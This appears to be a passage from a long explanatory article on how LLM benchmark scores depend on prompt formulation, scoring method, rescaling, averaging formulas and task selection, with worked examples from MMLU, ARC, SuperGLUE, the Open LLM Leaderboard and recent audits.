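Disagreements over formulation became public in 2023, when people noticed conflicting MMLU scores for the same models. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the leaderboard's staff ran three versions of the test, from the original code, lm-eval and HELM, on one set of models. According to Biderman and colleagues, the scores differed widely and even the order of the models changed. One difference between the versions was that the original code compared letters, whereas lm-eval at the time used the hybrid formulation and compared full answer texts.

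ARC-Challenge had the same problem, though it got less publicity. Gu and colleagues collected six published scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, ranging from 43.2 to 53.7. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the Open LLM Leaderboard gave 60.2 and Meta's own model card gave 78.6. Both scores were labeled "25-shot", but the leaderboard used the cloze formulation and Meta used letters. The model's lead over Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters was 0.8 points on the leaderboard and 11.0 points on the model card.

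Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reran the benchmark on the major models with the same five solved examples per subject and, except for Claude, the same prompts. The models had to write the letter of their answer. Stanford CRFM published every prompt and prediction and compared its scores with those the developers had reported.

OLMES, by contrast, is a written standard. It fixes the prompts, five hand-picked solved examples per task and the length correction for each dataset. It also requires evaluators to test each model with both the cloze and the multiple-choice formulation and keep the better score, so that one table can cover weak and strong models. However, the higher of two noisy scores is on average a little too high, and two models in the same column may have been scored with different formulations. OLMES also covers only base models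 and always uses solved examples, so it doesn't establish how to test an instruction-tuned model zero-shot.

Biderman and colleagues set lm-eval's defaults to match what developers who train large models do, if those developers broadly agree. Otherwise they follow the benchmark's official code, and failing that, whatever people who mainly evaluate models agree on. They give practical reasons, including that developers are harder to persuade and that many users will copy the developers anyway. This makes scores easier to compare, but it also lets the companies being tested decide how their models are tested.

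Researchers still don't fully agree on some basic points. For MMLU, Biderman and colleagues consider the mean over all questions correct and say that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several points. Gu and colleagues recommend averaging the subject scores and report that the choice generally makes little difference.

### Which set-ups give a reliable signal

Most of these conventions rest on habit or on which method gives higher scores. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for a better basis. Their example is a developer who trains a small model on each of several candidate collections of training text and adopts the collection whose model scores best.

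The team, from the University of Oslo, evaluated 26 base models of 2 billion parameters on 80 tasks. Each model had trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish, and the models differed only in their training data. The team tested each one at 11 points during training under many combinations of eight choices. It then judged each combination by three criteria:

- *Monotonicity*: scores should rise as training goes on.
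- *Non-randomness*: the best model should be far above chance, relative to the noise in the scores.
- *Ranking consistency*: the order of the models should not keep changing from one point in training to the next.

Each percentage in the table is a win rate, the share of comparisons that an option won, averaged over the three criteria. Each comparison is between two set-ups that differ in only one choice. The last column covers three larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

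| Choice | Options | Best for 2B models | Best for larger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved examples | none, five | five (70%) | five |
| Prompt wordings | one, mean of several, best of several | several | several |
| Formulation | cloze, multiple-choice, hybrid | cloze (76%) | cloze (61%) |
| Length correction | none, characters, mutual information | characters (55%) | characters |
| Metric | accuracy, two measures based on probability | answer probability (93%) | answer probability (63%) |
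| Averaging | over tasks, over categories | little difference | little difference |
| Rescaling of scores | four methods | no consistent winner | no consistent winner |
| Word choice in written answers | likeliest token, random sampling | sampling (64%), Norwegian only | not tested |

*Answer probability* is the probability a model assigns to the right answer, averaged over the questions. It works well early in training because it captures gradual progress that accuracy misses. If the probability of the right option rises from 10% to 30% while a wrong option stays at 35%, accuracy doesn't change.

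Five solved examples, several prompt wordings, and answer probability with the character correction worked well at both model sizes. The best choice of formulation and metric depends more on size. The win rate for multiple-choice rose from 20% with the small models to 38% with the larger ones, and the win rate for accuracy rose from 6% to 37%. On ranking consistency alone, multiple-choice rose from 33% to 71%. For Norwegian, the larger models did best with the hybrid formulation.

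In the study, the ranking of six Norwegian models depended heavily on the set-up. The model trained on the MADLAD-400 web collection came first under one set-up and last under another, while two models trained on machine-translated text moved from the bottom to the top. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order, if there were no ties. A developer using these rankings to choose training data would have chosen a different kind under each set-up.

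| | Set-up A | Set-up B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formulation | cloze | multiple-choice |
| Metric | accuracy | answer probability |
| Length correction | none | characters |
| Averaging | over categories | over tasks |
| Rescaling | relative to chance | relative to the spread of scores |

Both set-ups used five solved examples, so this isn't a zero-shot result. They also differ in five ways, and Qian and colleagues use them to show what can go wrong, so −0.6 shouldn't be taken as the usual amount of disagreement. Set-up B looks particularly unsuitable for small models. With lettered options, answer probability is the probability the model gives the right letter, so a model that has learned to reply with letters gets credit even if it chooses among them at random. Set-up A isn't ideal either, since it uses the least informative metric.

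The recommendations also call for some caution, because no independent record shows which model was really best, and a set-up could meet all three criteria while measuring something narrow. The comparison of formulations covers only Finnish and Norwegian, and three larger models is a small sample. Still, the result on solved examples weakens the case for zero-shot averages. Prompts with five examples did better than prompts with none on all three criteria, most clearly on monotonicity, where they won 84% of comparisons. Instruction-tuned models may need the examples less, because they are more likely to understand the task from an instruction alone.

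### Wrappers and chat templates

Evaluators of instruction-tuned models have to decide what to put around the test question, a choice that hardly comes up with base models. Developers usually tune a model on text in a fixed layout. For a chatbot, this layout is the *chat template*, a set of special markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Each model family has its own template.

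Wu and colleagues used a simpler wrapper of this kind, borrowed from Alpaca, for their GPT-style models. Using it at test time is sensible, since a model should do best on prompts like those it was trained on. But the wrapper complicates the comparison with untuned models, and it may also complicate comparisons with Wu and colleagues' T5 models if those were tested without one.

Every choice of prompt template affects the comparison between models. If the evaluator uses each model's own template, the layout is familiar to every model, but the text differs between model families. A single plain prompt keeps the text identical but may suit some models much better than others. Log-likelihood scoring can also misjudge chatbots. A chatbot may tend to open its reply with a phrase like "The correct answer is", so the probability of a bare "B" as the first token is a poor guide to what it would have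 answered.

Developers can also exploit the format. Biderman and colleagues report that some people tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of lm-eval.

### Written answers

Letting the model write its answer avoids some of these problems and is closer to how people use chatbots. It is often the only option, because many companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the probabilities. But then somebody has to decide whether the written answer is right.

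The same answer can be worded in many ways, so a perfect marking program would have to recognise when two texts mean the same thing. The best programs for that are language models, which are what the test is meant to evaluate. Biderman and colleagues call this the *Key Problem* and distinguish three ways around it. Evaluators can restrict the possible answers, for instance to four options, so that a simple program can mark them, but few real uses of a model restrict answers this way. They can have another language model do the marking, which brings in that model's errors. Or they can pay people to do it, but people are slow and expensive and also make mistakes.

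Most multiple-choice tests with written answers use the first method, searching the text for a letter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works in eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with ten recent models and 48,662 questions. The researchers scored the same models with both methods on RedSage-Bench.

| Model | Letter extracted from written answer | Log-likelihood |
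| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4 (31 billion parameters) | 45.7 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.6 (35 billion parameters) | 85.9 | 59.2 |

Qwen leads by 40.2 points with written answers, and Gemma leads by 27.4 with log-likelihoods. Gemma probably scores lower on written answers because it often writes ones that the extraction rules can't parse. On another task in the audit, the software found a usable answer in only 2 of Gemma's 1,000 responses. Qwen reasons in writing before it answers, and it probably does worse with log-likelihoods because that method doesn't let it.

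These two are extreme cases. The scoring method affected eight of the ten models, and the median difference among them was 2.8 points. That is small by comparison, but many published improvements are no larger. Berriche and colleagues don't consider either method better in general. Biderman and colleagues lean towards written answers for predicting how a model will do in real use, and towards log-likelihoods for base models and small models that can't yet write a usable answer.

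Written answers also allow more things to go wrong. The audit found 15 kinds of fault in all, and some of them had nothing to do with the models' knowledge:

- RedSage-Bench stopped each response at the first line break. For Qwen3.6 that came before the answer, so the software received nothing. Removing the rule raised the score by 85.9 points.
- SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The model scored 0.3%, because the marking program found a few matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens it scored 81.4%.
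- One task in CTI-Bench left unreadable responses out of the total. Gemma-4's two readable answers were both right, so it scored 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

When Berriche and colleagues applied the same rules to all eight benchmarks as far as possible, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose on every benchmark, which suggests that the original rules had put it at a particular disadvantage. The new rules also involve judgement, since a language model now does the marking, and Berriche and colleagues don't present their version as the correct one. The exact failure rates may be specific to cybersecurity, but faults like a wrong token limit could occur in any field.

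### Rewording the question or the instructions

Even with the layout and the scoring method fixed, the wording of the prompt can affect the score. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) reworded MMLU, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) and AMEGA (open questions about medical cases), then gave the original and reworded versions to 23 models, zero-shot. One set of changes replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the grammar, for example from active to passive.

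On MMLU, the synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and the grammatical changes by 1.64. The ranking of the models barely changed, with a Kendall's tau of 0.98 for the synonyms and 0.99 for the grammar. On the other two tests, the synonyms lowered scores less, but the ranking was less stable, with a tau between 0.87 and 0.93 across both kinds of change. GPT-4.1-Nano, for instance, fell from 8th to 12th place on SQuAD after the synonym changes. The size of the effect on scores is therefore not a reliable guide to the effect on the ranking.

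Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on surface word patterns. The MMLU result is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because some of the synonyms made the questions harder. In one of their examples, the right answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. This could help explain why larger models lost more on MMLU, since they probably knew more of the established terms. Their scores also had more room to fall than those of models near chance.

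The instructions are easier to vary without changing the difficulty. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts for MMLU and 20 for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and tried them zero-shot on three instruction-tuned models of up to about 7 billion parameters, using five random samples of questions. With 200 MMLU questions per sample, the five samples produced five different top prompts for Mistral, four for Qwen2.5 and three for Phi-3-mini. The poor prompts were consistently poor, but the order of the good ones depended largely on which questions were sampled.

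An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best one is therefore partly reporting luck. Du and colleagues suggest choosing a prompt by its mean score minus a penalty for variation between samples, but this gave mixed results. Averaging over several prompts, as Wei and colleagues did for FLAN, avoids the choice. Qian and colleagues also found several prompts better than one. They warn against taking the highest score, because it exceeds the mean even when a model is guessing. At the first measurement in training, when their models had learned very little, the highest accuracy was 3.0 points above the mean.

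### What evaluators should publish

Readers can account for these effects only if they know what the evaluator did, and often they can't find out. For each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings, such as the prompt template and the rule for extracting answers. They could not reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

Biderman and colleagues mainly advise evaluators to publish their exact code. If they can't, they should at least publish the full prompts, the settings for generating text and the rules for extracting answers. Prompts alone are not enough, because two programs can score the same prompt differently. Evaluators should also disclose how much they experimented with prompts and for which models, and they should not tune a prompt to suit one model. Scores copied from another paper need a clear label unless the same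 code produced them.

They also ask evaluators to publish the models' outputs and to read a small batch before running the full test. Reading even a few of Qwen3.6's empty responses would have exposed the line-break rule. Published outputs let other people apply a different marking rule without rerunning the models, even if the developers have since withdrawn them. Berriche and colleagues did this with stored responses to a task in AthenaBench, where the official program had skipped every answer it couldn't read. When they assigned those answers the largest possible error, nine of the ten models lost points, and the median loss was 55.9.

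## How task scores are scaled and weighted before averaging

The task mean gives each of k tasks a weight of 1/k, but a task affects the ranking only to the extent that the models' scores on it differ. Tasks on which all the models score about the same have little effect on their order, which can be decided by a single task on which they differ by forty points.

### Implicit weights

Take a group of models, and let M be a model's task mean and sⱼ its score on task j. The variance of M, which measures how widely the averages differ, splits exactly into one part per task:

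share of task j = Cov(sⱼ, M) / (k × Var(M))

Cov is the covariance, which is large when the models' scores on a task vary widely and rise with their averages. The shares add up to 100%. A task has a negative share if models with low averages tend to score higher on it.

For LLaMA, Alpaca and LaMini-LLaMA, SST has a share of 37% and the two MultiNLI sets together have 50%, although the three tasks have a combined nominal weight of 20%. OpenBookQA has a share of 0.4% and ReCoRD −9%. The shares also depend on which models are compared. Across all 35 models in the paper by Wu and colleagues, SST and MultiNLI have a combined share of only about 31%, because those models differ greatly in size and the larger ones do better on most tasks.

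Tasks with more room for improvement tend to have more influence on the average. *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) makes this point about its own average over a suite of image tasks called VTAB, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) repeats it. For current models, *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives ranges of 50 to 80 on GPQA (expert-level science questions) and 40 to 99 on HumanEval (programming), while the leading models all score near 95 on HellaSwag. In a plain average of the three, HumanEval would have roughly twice the influence of GPQA, and HellaSwag would have almost none.

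Composite indicators in other fields have the same problem. Paruolo (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, examined five of them, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In many cases, a component's stated importance was very different from its actual effect. Because the components were correlated, it was often impossible to achieve the stated importance by changing the weights.

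Near-duplicate tasks add to the imbalance. If the two MultiNLI sets count as one task, LaMini-LLaMA's lead over Alpaca shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.9. VTAB has a milder version of this problem because some of its tasks use the same images.

Developers can also use implicit weights to decide which tasks to train on. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows how to find the fewest datasets a developer must train on to top a ranking by task mean. The developer sorts the datasets by how much training on each could raise its score, then picks from the largest gain down until the total gain covers the deficit. Alpaca trails LaMini-LLaMA by 51.1 points in total, so raising both of its MultiNLI scores to 64.8 would close the gap with no change on the other thirteen tasks.

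### Three means of the same scores

Choosing between the task mean, the example-weighted mean and the category mean also means choosing weights. Except for the published task means, the figures below were calculated from Wu and colleagues' scores.

| Average | LLaMA | Alpaca | LaMini-LLaMA | Alpaca's lead over LLaMA | LaMini-LLaMA's lead over Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task mean | 58.3 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
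| Example-weighted mean | 58.9 | 59.7 | 67.4 | 0.8 | 7.7 |
| Category mean | 63.0 | 68.5 | 70.7 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

The models rank in the same order in every row, but the apparent benefit of tuning depends on the weighting. Under the example-weighted mean, Alpaca's tuning barely raised the score and LaMini's raised it a lot, whereas under the category mean, Alpaca's 52,000 instructions produced most of the gain that LaMini's 2.58 million did.

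The example-weighted mean differs because four datasets (ReCoRD, HellaSwag and the two MultiNLI sets) contain 81% of the 48,979 questions. MultiNLI contributes 9.9 points to LaMini-LLaMA's lead over Alpaca, and the other thirteen tasks reduce that lead by 2.1 points. Dataset size mostly reflects how easy the questions were to collect, so it is a poor guide to a task's importance.

The category mean weights datasets unequally. Wu and colleagues sort the tasks into eight categories, five of which contain a single dataset. SST, a test of film reviews, is the only dataset in its category, so it gets a weight of 12.5%. The five multiple-choice question-answering datasets, including ARC, share a category, so each gets 2.5%, a fifth of SST's weight.

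Wu and colleagues' incorrect "micro-average" label matters because, for Alpaca, the example-weighted mean is 2.6 points below the task mean.

The gap between these two means has a simple formula. If n is the number of questions in a task and s the model's score on it,

example-weighted mean − task mean = Cov(n, s) / (average n)

The unweighted mean and the mean weighted by task size agree when a model does equally well on large and small tasks. They nearly agree for LLaMA because its high scores on ReCoRD and HellaSwag offset its low scores on MultiNLI.

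The same formula applies within MMLU, with its 57 subjects in place of tasks. The covariance depends on the model, which helps explain why Biderman and colleagues and Gu and colleagues disagree about how much the choice of mean matters. Biderman and colleagues prefer the mean over questions because the benchmark's official script computes it. Papers often don't state which mean they used, so readers have to infer it from the subject scores, if the paper gives them.

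Reweighting often changes the margins between models more than their order. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks that require software tools, averages nine metrics. A language model judges six of them, so its scores carry 67% of the weight. Giving the judged and the computed metrics equal weight raises Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.788 to 0.826, but the new ranking has a Kendall's tau of at least 0.974 with the old one. The VTAB researchers tried seven alternatives to the plain mean, and all agreed closely with it (tau above 0.87).

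### Metrics that start from different places

The LaMini average mixes accuracies with an F1 score for ReCoRD. Both run from 0 to 100, but equal numbers need not mean equal performance. F1 is defined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a yes-or-no task, precision is the share of the model's yes answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true yes cases it finds. On MRPC, a program that always answers yes has a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 81.2, well above its accuracy. Its Matthews correlation, a third metric, is 0 by convention, as it is for any program that always gives the same answer.

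Shavrina and Malykh (2021) point out in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* that GLUE and SuperGLUE average all three kinds of metric together. When a task has two metrics, these suites average them first. For MRPC, that would give the always-yes program 74.8 and an always-no program 15.8, a gap of 59.0 points even though neither program uses the input. With accuracy alone, the gap is 36.8 points.

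### Rescaling scores before averaging

Rescaling tries to make scores from different tasks comparable. The table gives the three common methods for a score s.

| Method | Rescaled score | What it corrects | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 100 × (s − chance) / (100 − chance) | differences in chance level | little, but the spread of scores still varies between tasks |
| Z-score | (s − mean of the models) / standard deviation of the models | differences in average and spread | scores lose their absolute meaning, and small differences can become large |
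| Min-max | (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | differences in range | the same, and one extreme model can change every score |

Baseline rescaling multiplies each difference between models by 100 / (100 − chance). This factor is 2 for a task with two options, 1.5 for three, 1.33 for four and 1 for a task where guessing scores zero. On the LaMini table, with chance set at 0 for ReCoRD, the averages become 32.0, 40.0 and 45.6.

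Hugging Face adopted this method in the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that raw scores had made MMLU-Pro, which usually offers ten options, look harder than GPQA, which offers four. Most models were in fact close to guessing on GPQA. The announcement acknowledges that rescaling in effect changes each benchmark's weight, and gives an example in which it reverses a ranking:

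| | Free-form task | Two-option task | Raw mean | Rescaled mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 52 | 26 | 2 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 25 | 5 |

The reversal depends on the leaderboard's rule of setting every score below chance to 0, which a maintainer explained in reply to Ilyasch2 in *Raw results to normalized results*. Without that rule, B's 40 would become −20, its mean would be −5, and A would win again. The rule makes sense here, since a score of 40 on a two-option task is probably bad luck. But lucky scores above chance still count, so random guessing averages more than 0. On RTE, which has two options and 277 questions, a random guesser would average about 2.4 after rescaling.

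In the Open LLM Leaderboard v2 formula, the multiplier depends only on a benchmark's chance level, so an easy yes-or-no test gets a larger multiplier than GPQA. This contradicts Alina Lozovskaia, one of the maintainers, who said in an interview for InfoQ's *Hugging Face Upgrades Open LLM Leaderboard v2 for Enhanced AI Model Comparison* (2024) that the method gives more weight to benchmarks where models perform close to random.

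Baseline rescaling also requires the right baseline. In the forum thread *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the user ekurtic pointed out that about 17% of MMLU-Pro questions have only three to nine options, while the leaderboard assumed that every question had ten. The true chance level must therefore lie between about 10.2% and 14.0%, so random guessing could score up to 4.4 points after rescaling instead of zero. The maintainers agreed that the assumption didn't fit every question and invited a correction, but later closed the discussion for inactivity.

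The problem is more serious on MRPC, where always answering yes scores 68.4. With chance at 50%, that score becomes 36.8, which looks like substantial ability. Using the always-yes score as the baseline instead would lower LLaMA to 0, Alpaca to 18.7 and LaMini-LLaMA to 24.1. But it would also raise the multiplier to 3.2, giving MRPC more weight than any other task in the suite.

Z-scores and min-max also equalise the spread, which removes much of the implicit weighting, even when a task's spread is small for a good reason. Across Wu and colleagues' 35 models, the standard deviation is 17.7 points on SST and 4.4 on WiC. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a point on WiC count four times as much as one on SST, although 16 of the models almost certainly gave WiC the same answer every time. Applying min-max to the three models in the table makes a difference of 0.8 points on OpenBookQA,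 or four questions, count as much as 40.6 points on SST.

Min-max scaling is still used for tasks whose metrics have no common scale. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data-science competitions, uses it to combine metrics where lower is better, such as prediction error, with metrics where higher is better. The best model in each competition gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

The scores then depend on who takes part. GPT-J and LLaMA tie on the task mean, but under min-max with LaMini-LLaMA as the only other model, LLaMA leads GPT-J by 19 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With the 111-million-parameter Cerebras-GPT as the third model instead, GPT-J leads by 13. (That calculation leaves out MRPC and WiC, where all three models have the same score and the formula would divide by zero.)

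If scores are scaled against fixed reference systems, adding a model leaves the others' scores unchanged. *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether models can improve AI agents, weights each of its five benchmarks by the inverse of the gap between a weak reference system and a stronger one, so closing the whole gap earns the same credit on every benchmark. The weights range from 7.4% to 29.1%, so the largest gap must be about four times the smallest. In a plain mean, the benchmark with the largest gap would have had about four times the influence of the one with the smallest. The weights still depend on the reference systems, and a small gap that is partly due to chance produces a large weight.

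Qian and colleagues, as noted earlier, found no rescaling method that consistently gave the most reliable signal.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh object to the arithmetic mean itself. For k scores, the alternatives they consider are

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ)^(1/k)

harmonic mean = k / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₖ)

The geometric and harmonic means both penalise a low score more than the arithmetic mean does, so a model can't easily make up for failure on one task with excellence on another. Shavrina and Malykh also argue from precedent, noting that F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and that hardware testers use geometric means for speeds measured relative to a reference machine.

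One paper recalculated several leaderboards as of May 2021. On SuperGLUE, humans moved from third place to first, ahead of the model DeBERTa, and on GLUE they moved from sixteenth to first. The paper concludes that models had not yet reached human level on SuperGLUE.

However, the SuperGLUE result comes from a change of tasks. The paper's arithmetic means cover eight tasks, while its geometric and harmonic means cover ten, including two diagnostic sets on which humans do much better.

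| SuperGLUE average | Humans | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, eight tasks | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Geometric, eight tasks | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| Arithmetic, ten tasks | 89.4 | 88.3 |
| Geometric, ten tasks | 88.7 | 87.6 |

The arithmetic and geometric means give the same winner when both are computed on the same tasks. The GLUE reversal probably has a similar cause, since DeBERTa also has the higher geometric mean on the eight GLUE scores that the paper prints (89.7 against about 85.0). For XTREME, a multilingual suite, the paper gives the leading model a geometric mean of 81.7 and an arithmetic mean of 81.1. These cannot both come from the same set of positive scores, because the geometric mean of such a set is never larger than the arithmetic mean.

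On the LaMini table, the choice of formula again changes only the margins between models. The last column gives Alpaca's gain over LLaMA as a fraction of LaMini-LLaMA's gain over LLaMA, so results on different scales can be compared.

| Method | LLaMA | Alpaca | LaMini-LLaMA | Distance covered by Alpaca |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 58.3 | 62.3 | 65.7 | 54% |
| Geometric mean | 55.7 | 60.0 | 64.2 | 50% |
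| Harmonic mean | 53.2 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 46% |
| Mean after baseline rescaling | 32.0 | 40.0 | 45.6 | 58% |
| Mean of z-scores | −0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 79% |
| Mean after min-max (0 to 100) | 33.3 | 56.6 | 63.3 | 77% |

The case for the two alternatives is weaker for accuracies than for hardware speeds. Because the geometric mean responds to relative changes, raising MultiNLI from 34.4 to 35.4 raises LLaMA's average as much as raising ReCoRD from 91.4 to 94.1, even though both MultiNLI scores are barely distinguishable from guessing. Rescaling first so that guessing scores 0 doesn't help, because LLaMA's 50.0 on WiC becomes 0, which makes the whole geometric mean 0. Shavrina and Malykh themselves note that zero and negative scores are a problem.

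Switching from accuracy to error rate can also reverse a ranking based on the geometric mean. Suppose one model scores 99 and 80 on two tasks and another scores 90 on both. The second has the higher geometric mean accuracy (90.0 against 89.0), but the first has the lower geometric mean error rate (4.5 against 10.0). The second model has the better arithmetic mean on both measures.

A few failures can largely determine a harmonic mean. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that tests how well AI agents make software run faster and takes the harmonic mean of 498 results. The worst ten tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the submission. The paper accepts that penalising failures is reasonable, but a difference in rank may then reflect only a handful of them. The effect is milder for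 multiple-choice accuracies because they rarely get close to zero. For example, LLaMA's two MultiNLI scores make up 20% of the denominator of its harmonic mean, compared with a nominal weight of 13%.

Geometric means are easier to justify for quantities where ratios matter. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses one to combine the energy that models consume on seven benchmarks, but uses the arithmetic mean for benchmark scores. If energy were summed, benchmarks with long answers would have the most influence. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, would account for 27–36% of the variation, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, for 3–7%. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounts for 9–20%. The sum and the geometric mean still rank the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.985.

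## How the choice of tasks changes the ranking

In the LaMini table, LaMini-LLaMA has the highest published average, followed by Alpaca and then LLaMA. Leaving out the six classification tasks reverses that order, with LLaMA averaging 64.4, Alpaca 63.5 and LaMini-LLaMA 62.2 on the other nine. Adding back only SST, the film-review task, puts Alpaca first.

| Suite | LLaMA | Alpaca | LaMini-LLaMA |
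| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine tasks, no classification | **64.4** | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| The same nine and SST | 63.3 | **65.8** | 65.4 |
| All fifteen tasks | 58.3 | 62.3 | **65.7** |

All three rows use the scores that Wu and colleagues published, so they differ only in the choice of tasks.

### Two defensible suites

The fifteen-task suite is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know which model to use straight away on a mix of short language tasks, which could well include sorting texts into given categories. For example, a company that wants to separate happy customers from angry ones has good reason to include SST, a sentiment benchmark, in the average.

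The nine-task suite is suited to measuring how much a model knows and how well it judges what is plausible. A developer might use it to choose a model to train further or to check whether tuning has damaged a model. Classification tasks obscure these abilities because a base model's scores on them depend heavily on its preference for one label.

The nine-task result is the weaker of the two. LLaMA leads LaMini-LLaMA by only 2.2 points on those tasks, and some of that lead may come from the prompt wrapper, whereas it trails by 7.4 points on all fifteen. LaMini-LLaMA's five losses to LLaMA add up to 30.0 points, less than its 40.6-point gain on SST. LaMini-LLaMA will therefore rank ahead of LLaMA on any suite of these tasks that includes SST, and just over half of all possible suites include it.

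Across the 17 models that Wu and colleagues tuned, the mean on the six classification tasks rose by an average of 8.9 points, while the mean on the other nine tasks rose by only 0.1. The nine-task mean rose for twelve models and fell for the three Flan-T5 models and the two largest models, GPT-J and LLaMA. GPT-J gained 6.4 points on the full suite but lost 3.2 on the nine tasks. A researcher who had run only those nine would probably have concluded that tuning on the 2.58 million instructions had very little effect.

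### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery*, by Dehghani, Tay and colleagues at Google, appears to be the first systematic study of this effect. They took the SuperGLUE scores of about 55 models, mostly variants of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Developers had trained these models on the tasks, so the scores are not zero-shot. Dehghani and colleagues averaged the scores for every combination of the eight tasks and ranked the models again each time.

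There are 70 ways to choose a suite of four tasks from eight. Across those suites, six different models ranked first. The top three places had almost 60 different orderings of models, and so did the top five.

The second result is less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the models were small modifications of one another and the count treats a swap between fourth and fifth place as a new order. Some of the swaps would presumably also have happened with the same tasks but different test questions. About 49 models never came first, although six did at least once. The experiment is good evidence that the tasks can decide which of several similar models comes first, but not that a poor model can win easily.

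Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability in other fields. They ranked 32 image models on VTAB, the suite of 19 image tasks, and each of its three task categories had a different winner. Rankings on single tasks had an average Kendall's tau of about 0.60 with the ranking on the full suite, and for some tasks it was negative. In Long Range Arena, a suite for models that handle long inputs, leaving out one task changed the winner in two of the four cases they list.

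*The Benchmark Lottery* describes *task selection bias*, in which a model's position depends on which tasks researchers have accepted as standard. A different but equally sensible set might have favoured another model. The title refers to the developer's gamble that a new method will happen to fit the accepted tasks.

The bias can also affect what people build. Dehghani and colleagues count eight GLUE tasks, seven of which test the relation between two pieces of text. Transformers have an advantage on these tasks because they can compare the two texts word by word as they process them. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that other, equally practical tasks might have encouraged work on other designs. Reviewers add to the pressure by asking for results on the familiar suites. Every paper on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations used GLUE.

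When a field has no standard tests, researchers choose their own and may settle on a set-up that suits their model, perhaps without realising it. *The Benchmark Lottery* calls this "rigging the lottery". In work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, different papers divide the same data differently and report different metrics, and the ranking of methods can change with the metric. Papers on Atari games, a common test for AI agents, have used anywhere from a few games to 57, and some researchers leave out the experiments that failed.

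The same can happen with zero-shot suites. An evaluation harness fixes how to run each task, but the user chooses the tasks and can run thirty and report fifteen. Nothing suggests that Wu and colleagues did this, and their table includes five tasks on which their largest model got worse.

### Different subjects, different winners

Rankings of newer models also depend on the tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, the revised BenchHub paper, ranks its 15 open models separately for each of six subjects. For the median model, the best and worst positions were five places apart across subjects, three across the three kinds of skill, and two between culture-specific and general questions. Of the 105 pairs of models, 31 (29.5%) changed order between the science ranking and the art and sports ranking. Assuming no ties, Kendall's tau between those two rankings was about 0.41.

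A developer is unlikely to test a general model only on art and sports, so the BenchHub team also compared more realistic mixtures. They drew tests of 1,000 questions from their collection in four ways:

- at random
- with set shares for each subject
- in the proportions of MixEval, a benchmark meant to resemble real users' questions
- in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer

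They repeated each method 100 times. A model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points between the methods in English and by 5.0 points in Korean. In 53.3% of the English comparisons between two methods, a model's ranks differed by more than chance would explain. With 100 tests per method, however, even a slight shift in rank can be more than chance would explain. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the mixture has an effect than that the effect is large, and they accept that the broad order of the models can stay the same.

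Benchmarks used to measure general ability differ in their mix of subjects. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena and more than half of both MixEval and MMLU. Science, technology and mathematics questions make up 76.1% of the Korean counterpart of MMLU, so a model's scores on the English and Korean tests can differ because of subject matter alone.

### When two benchmarks share a label

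One might try to avoid the problem by picking a few benchmarks for each ability based on their labels. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks for the same ability agree. Their software searches about 70,000 existing test questions for ones that match a described use. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, they ranked eight models both on that benchmark and on the retrieved questions. They kept only uses whose retrieved questions human reviewers had judged at least partly relevant on average.

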